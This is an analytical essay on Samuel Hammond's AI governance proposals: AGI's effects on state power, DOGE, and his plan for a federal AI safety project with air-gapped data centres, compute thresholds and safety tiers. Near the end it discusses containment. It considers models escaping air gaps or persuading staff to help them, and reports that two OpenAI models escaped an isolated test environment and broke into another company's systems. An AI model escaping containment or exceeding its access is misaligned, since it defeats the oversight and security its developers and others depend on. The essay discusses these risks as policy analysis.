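Hammond was more even-handed about the outcome in a later academic paper. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) described two ways a state could leave the narrow corridor. A "despotic Leviathan" uses AGI to watch and control its citizens. An "absent Leviathan" loses authority because private groups gain more from AGI than it does. Bullock and colleagues didn't say which was more likely. They expected an arms race over what the state can see, as has already happened with money. Electronic payments made the economy much more visible to governments, and then cryptocurrencies gave people new ways to launder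 funds.

They also saw a danger in enforcement that works too well. Drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and police mostly let them. Tesla's driving software had an option to do the same, but in 2022, after talks with the American road safety regulator, the company issued a recall to disable it. When software makes every small breach visible, officials may end up enforcing rules that legislators assumed nobody would apply strictly, and a state could become more oppressive without passing any new laws.

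### Objections

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, answered the 2025 paper by name in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They regard AI as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, makes large societies manageable by summarising them. Every summary leaves something out. A price omits most of what went into making a product, and a census category omits most of a person's life.

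They particularly objected to the idea that AGI could cure bureaucracy by carrying out leaders' decisions quickly and faithfully. Much of officials' work involves choosing between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. The New Deal's Work Projects Administration, for example, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Such a choice is political, so more computing power doesn't settle it.

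Dictators face a different problem, which Farrell and Shalizi described by drawing on the political scientist Eddie Yang. A regime that punishes open dissent has little data on what dissent looks like before it breaks out, so it has little with which to train an AI system to predict dissent. Lower officials can also doctor the documents that a system reads, much as Chinese provincial officials have manipulated their growth statistics. Farrell and Shalizi tentatively predicted that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect.

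Some of this is a little unfair to Bullock and colleagues, who offered a single vast AGI system as one possibility and warned that it could concentrate power in very few hands. Farrell and Shalizi also relied in places on the weaknesses of current models, such as poor handling of unusual cases, and models are changing too fast for an argument to depend on those. Their point about incomparable goals is much stronger because it would apply even to a perfect machine. It implies that whoever sets the machine's priorities is governing, though it doesn't show that the state will stay as strong as it is.

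The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) made a more radical objection in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, which the UC Law Journal published in 2026. They argued that AI damages courts, universities, the press and democracy even when it works as its makers intend. They said that people lose the skills they hand over to machines, and that automated decisions remove the moments at which colleagues would have stopped to argue. They also said that people who deal with software deal less with one another, and so lose the shared purpose that holds an institution together.

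Hartzog and Silbey's argument challenges Hammond's starting point. Hammond treated slow procedure mainly as a burden that organisations exist to avoid and technology can reduce. For Hartzog and Silbey, reflection and conflict are how an institution notices its errors and earns people's trust. Both views can be right about different procedures, but a government that measured only speed and cost would cut a judge's duty to hear both sides, which is slow for a good reason, along with a benefits office's needless repeat requests for the same document.

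Hartzog and Silbey's conclusion that AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions goes well beyond this argument. In a reply summarised in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, the law professor Andrew Perlman read them as saying that the damage comes from the technology's basic features and that better governance can't fix it. Yet they left room for rules that would limit AI's spread. How much skill or trust an institution loses probably depends on which tasks it hands over to AI, and should be measured case by case.

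### AI inside government since 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an order turning the US Digital Service, a team that improved government software, into the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, under Elon Musk. That month Hammond wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that software might eventually "eat the state". He imagined an "Uber for governance", in which competing platforms take over public functions, and thought DOGE was finally putting such a strategy into practice. His emphasis had changed markedly since his testimony thirteen months earlier.

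By September, DOGE had produced little in savings and few successful examples of automation, according to Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power* (2025) describes a different danger, the executive using AI to centralise power. The two accounts are compatible because the state can become stronger in one way and weaker in another, as when an administration gains control over its agencies while they lose the ability to do their work.

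It is uncertain how far ideas about AI caused the cuts. Farrell and Shalizi reported that someone close to DOGE had told one of them not to worry about losing expert staff, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and make most of the posts unnecessary. But in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell called such speculation only one justification among several. In any case, the plan had a timing problem, because staff cuts take effect before a replacement system can be built, tested and made to comply with the law.

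Hendrix (2025) reported in *Following DOGE, US States Pursue 'Efficiency' Initiatives* that dozens of American states had attempted their own efficiency programmes, many with the stated goal of using AI to find waste. This is evidence of demand, but not yet of results. The federal government's 2023 inventory listed more than 1,000 uses of AI, and Bullock and colleagues found that most of them produced or simplified data or supported a human decision. None was an agent carrying out varied and complex work by itself.

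People at the Niskanen Center, Hammond's old think tank, blamed rigid procedures for how little good tools achieve in government. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, was working there when she discussed the problem on Conversations with Tyler, in *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* (2025). She thought government clearly needed disruption because these procedures kept it from adapting, though she preferred to avoid DOGE's chaos. Hammond had made much the same point to Congress in 2023, when he warned against simply plugging AI into an outdated process.

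A case that Bullock and colleagues cited fits this explanation well. A tax department tested software for detecting sham companies. It identified fraudulent firms correctly, and inspectors confirmed on site that the firms did not exist. But the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

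## The proposal for a federal AI safety project

Hammond published his proposal for a federal AI safety project in Politico on 8 May 2023, after leaving the Niskanen Center's staff. The two essays he wrote on staff were about AI's indirect effects. By that spring he was also worried about the models themselves, and he wanted the federal government to train some of the most dangerous ones.

A week after the Politico essay, Hammond filled in the details in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation blog post that quotes the essay at length. He based his case for urgency on forecasts from Metaculus, a website where users predict future events. In two years, their forecast for "weak" AGI, meaning one system that could compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, had moved from around 2040 to 2026. On that loose definition, the date has turned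 out about right, at least for work done on a computer. Hammond concluded that the government had no time for its usual reviews and comment periods and needed something like the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

### Five functions and three tiers

The project would start by bringing together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety rules, which Hammond hoped would prevent a race between them. He wanted to compel the companies to take part, unlike the voluntary meeting the White House had just held, which he mocked as tea and biscuits with the vice president. Officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would oversee the project.

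The government would also build high-security data centres with an *air gap*, or no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model couldn't escape onto the internet. Companies would have to train and test risky models there, and would have to work together on safety and *alignment*, making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

The remaining two functions were less coercive. Academics and other outside scientists would get testbeds for studying how large models such as GPT-4 work internally. Government agencies would get a cloud platform for training their own models, which would keep sensitive data within the government and make it less dependent on any one company.

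To decide which work belonged in the secure facilities, Hammond borrowed the idea of safety levels from biology labs.

| Tier | Work it covers | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Research and products that use or extend existing large models | Nothing new |
| Orange | Models incrementally more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose its plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private |
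| Red | The largest training runs and other high-risk research | Do the work in secure government data centres under official oversight |

Hammond compared the red tier to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Negotiators would set the exact boundaries with input from experts. The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under American jurisdiction.

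Before training a model, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do, so officials need a way to sort projects in advance. Hammond suggested a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which special rules apply. A company knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before starting it, and only a few companies can afford a very large run. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and Hammond wrote that officials might have to lower the threshold after a breakthrough.

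President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used a compute threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to tell the government about planned training runs and share their safety test results, but the order didn't specify which tests to run. President Trump repealed it in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the order's threshold. Undisclosed runs since then are probably larger.

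### Why the government should train dangerous models

*Interpretability* is research into what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. Hammond thought companies would underfund it, because the work needs access to the biggest models and a lot of computing power but produces nothing to sell. His evidence was an OpenAI experiment that used GPT-4 to write an explanation of each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019 that was already obsolete. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations accounted for at least 80 percent of what the neuron did.

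Many of the more interesting neurons respond to several unrelated things, because training packs more concepts into a network than it has neurons. A company could train a model that is easier to interpret, though it would perform worse, but Hammond pointed out that nobody was eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on such a model.

The neuron count is weaker evidence than it looks, because explaining neurons one at a time works badly if a concept involves many of them. Researchers have since had more success studying patterns of activity across many neurons. As of 2026, they can turn some of a model's internal activity into readable text, which helps with monitoring, but nobody can fully explain how a large model works. AI companies paid for much of this progress, so Hammond was probably too pessimistic about private funding in general. But no company is known to have trained a frontier-sized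 model mainly to make it easier to interpret.

Hammond's more unusual argument was that the government should pay for training runs far larger than companies could justify commercially, including runs for models it had reason to think were dangerous. Officials would then learn about an ability years before it became cheap enough to sell. He also wanted researchers to deliberately train models to behave badly, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed. He thought this was too risky for a private company.

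Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money, enough for 120 training runs at $200 million each. In June he put GPT-4's cost at over $100 million, though the word "million" is missing from the text. At $100 million a run, the number doubles. Counting runs this way is a bit misleading because the project was meant to go well beyond GPT-4. If each run cost ten times as much, or $2 billion, $24 billion would pay for 12. Hammond thought "several billion dollars" would be enough, which would pay for two or three at most.

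*The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of a frontier training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is well below Hammond's, which was an upper bound. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, so $24 billion would pay for 49 runs of that size. The final run is also only a small part of the total cost. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to the final runs of released models.

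The change in company budgets is even larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. At that rate, $24 billion would have lasted 55 years. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, a rate at which $24 billion would last about seven months. Some of this spending presumably pays for serving customers rather than for training. Still, a government that wanted to see years ahead of the companies would now need far more than the sum Hammond called "pocket change".

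### The pause letter and Hammond's other requests

Hammond was arguing against the best-known proposal of that spring, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The open letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Daron Acemoglu, whose idea of a "narrow corridor" Hammond borrowed that summer.

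Hammond replied that the Manhattan Project had tried to master the atomic bomb rather than delay it. He also thought AGI would arrive whatever America did, short of an implausible worldwide crackdown. But the signatories also asked for shared safety rules, outside audits, official tracking of computing power and public money for safety research, and Hammond wanted all of these in some form. They disagreed mainly because the signatories wanted safety work to come before stronger models, while Hammond thought researchers needed stronger models to do that work.

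"Common Sense on AI", which Hammond wrote with Jon Askonas, a colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, is a calmer version of the argument. It separates a vertical axis of AI development, on which models get bigger and stronger, from a horizontal one, on which businesses put existing models to use. They argued that regulators should mostly leave the horizontal axis alone, because slowing it would mean losing large benefits and holding back the people building defences against things like AI spam. On the vertical axis, the government could make companies declare large training runs publicly and get approval before starting them. Wright (2023) used the same distinction in a segment title for *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, an interview with Hammond: "Let a thousand GPT-4 (but not GPT-5) plug-ins bloom."

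The tone is very different from the Politico essay's. Within two weeks of warning about "a superintelligence with unfathomable power", Hammond wrote with Askonas that a world-ending singularity was still science fiction. They thought that models seemed to become better aligned as they improved, because they understood more of the human context. They were more afraid that a global authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere would become totalitarian. Perhaps the scepticism was mostly Askonas's. The two views are compatible, since a small chance of catastrophe may justify a research project without justifying a world government. However, the case for the red tier weakens as that chance gets smaller.

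In June Hammond responded to a request for comment on how to hold AI developers accountable. The request came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, and NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 replies. In *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Hammond (2023) complained that the agency's definition of an AI system covered almost any software that makes a recommendation. He gave the example of the Internal Revenue Service's automated audits, which fall heavily on poor families because their returns are simple enough for a crude program to check. A more capable model might treat these families more fairly, but rules written for the crude program could block that improvement.

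Hammond wanted to reserve the strictest rules for systems at or above GPT-4's level. The few companies able to build them would have to disclose their plans and let outsiders audit their models' alignment and their own security. He expected falling training costs to make the threshold useless eventually, but thought it worth having because the next five years would probably be decisive.

His requests to Congress were more mundane. Hammond (2023), in *Funding the Bureau of Industry and Security*, asked a House subcommittee on 14 April for more money for the bureau, which enforces export controls on advanced chips. He signed as the Lincoln Network's senior economist, so he had changed jobs by then. He sent the Senate almost the same text on 12 May. The bureau had $191 million that year, and he backed the Biden administration's request for $222.4 million. That would include money for 247 enforcement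 posts, but he thought these might still be too few to stop smugglers and front companies, so he also asked for a report on whether the bureau could do its job. Congress seems not to have provided the money, because Hammond (2024), in *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security*, asked for $223.4 million a year later.

### Regulation by another name

Hammond distrusted AI regulation. He argued that licensing wouldn't stop criminals from using open models, and that industries with a lot to lose from AI would capture the process. But the tiers are also a form of regulation, because a company that may train its best model only in a government facility, under official supervision, effectively needs a licence.

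He answered that the rules would affect very little, because almost all commercial work falls in the green tier and only a handful of companies can afford frontier training runs. He also wanted to keep the project outside the usual regulatory process, where he expected algorithmic bias and music royalties to draw attention away from larger dangers.

The rules would affect few companies at first, but the leading companies would be inside the project while it set the boundaries that bind their smaller rivals. This would create an obvious opportunity for the regulatory capture Hammond feared, and skipping public comment would make it harder to spot. The rules would also stay narrow only if someone kept raising the threshold. Developers abroad now publish the weights of models well beyond GPT-4, so an orange tier left where Hammond set it would stop American companies from releasing models comparable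 to ones anyone can already download.

It's also unclear which law would let officials compel anybody. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the supply of essential materials and make companies accept defence contracts. Whether the act gives officials this power is disputed, especially without the agreement of Congress and the courts.

### Studying danger by creating it

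Hammond admitted that a project that builds the most powerful models to find out whether they are dangerous may itself cause a disaster. He wrote that he would rather test the idea of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to superintelligence, under controlled conditions where researchers might catch a hostile AI in the act. He argued that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists think, either everyone will die anyway or the project will find solid grounds for shutting down AI development.

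That argument leaves out time. If companies would reach dangerous models in ten years and the project reaches them in five, it has used up five years in which people might have solved alignment or agreed to stop. The project is worth doing only if the researchers learn enough to make up for that. They may well do so while the steps are small and a failed experiment does limited damage. A hard takeoff is different. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of AI self-improvement at scale without risking disaster.

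The air gap was the main protection in Hammond's proposal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems. An air gap is stricter than that isolation because it leaves no network connection to exploit. But people would still carry data and results in and out, and a capable model might persuade one of them to help it.

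Hammond also gave no rule for when to stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a government AGI project is a good idea, proposes some of the missing rules. Leaders would decide in advance which risks would halt the work, and technical staff could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse the next training run. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. These measures would all slow the project down, which conflicts with the plan's main selling point, speed.

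### The 2025 case against a Manhattan Project

By 2025, the meaning of "Manhattan Project" in AI policy had changed. Poneman (2024) noted in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that people used the phrase both for a project to advance AI and for one to constrain it. In 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a project to advance AI, a programme to race to AGI and acquire it.

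Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang criticized the version of the project in which the United States would race for a monopoly on superintelligence. They argued that rivals would respond. China would see a threat to its survival and might sabotage the project, and the conflict could escalate. Their warning got press attention, including from Nolan (2025) in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, because Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

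Hammond instead wanted to prevent a race, at least among companies, and to learn how models fail, and his plan put a civilian agency in charge. The objection therefore doesn't refute his plan, but some of it still applies, because a foreign government would see top-secret American data centres training the most powerful models in the world and could not easily confirm that the purpose was safety research.

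Hammond's only answer to this was to build the safety tiers in the United States first and make them international later. He pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he traced to a 1946 American report that grew out of the Manhattan Project. That history is discouraging, because the plan based on the report failed at the United Nations, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the agency didn't open until 1957.

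### What exists in 2026

The United States has no project like the one Hammond proposed. The government has more influence over frontier models than it did in 2023, but it mostly gets involved after a model is finished. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Hammond wanted mandatory disclosure before training. The timing matters because, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, thieves can steal a model while its developer is using it only internally, and a sufficiently powerful model could escape control before its training is complete.

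Officials have also used compulsion, in a way Hammond didn't propose. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Hammond had wanted more export-control staff for a very different job, catching chip smugglers. Nolan wrote that the new restrictions came with few rules and little transparency. Hammond had asked for a government that could act quickly outside its normal procedures, and this one did, but without the agreed tiers that would have let companies know what to expect.

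Companies also isolate some of their own work. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, which resembles an air gap, although the company can reverse this decision.

The idea of coordinating the leading companies has gained the most support. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the government to back an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less careful rivals would overtake it. Hammond had wanted to bring the companies together for much the same reason.

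The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions two other proposals from that summer, a bill that could let the government shut down dangerous systems and a call to place independent evaluators inside the labs. Hammond wanted to move the companies' riskiest work into government buildings. Sending evaluators to the companies is probably more realistic now that their computing budgets are so large.
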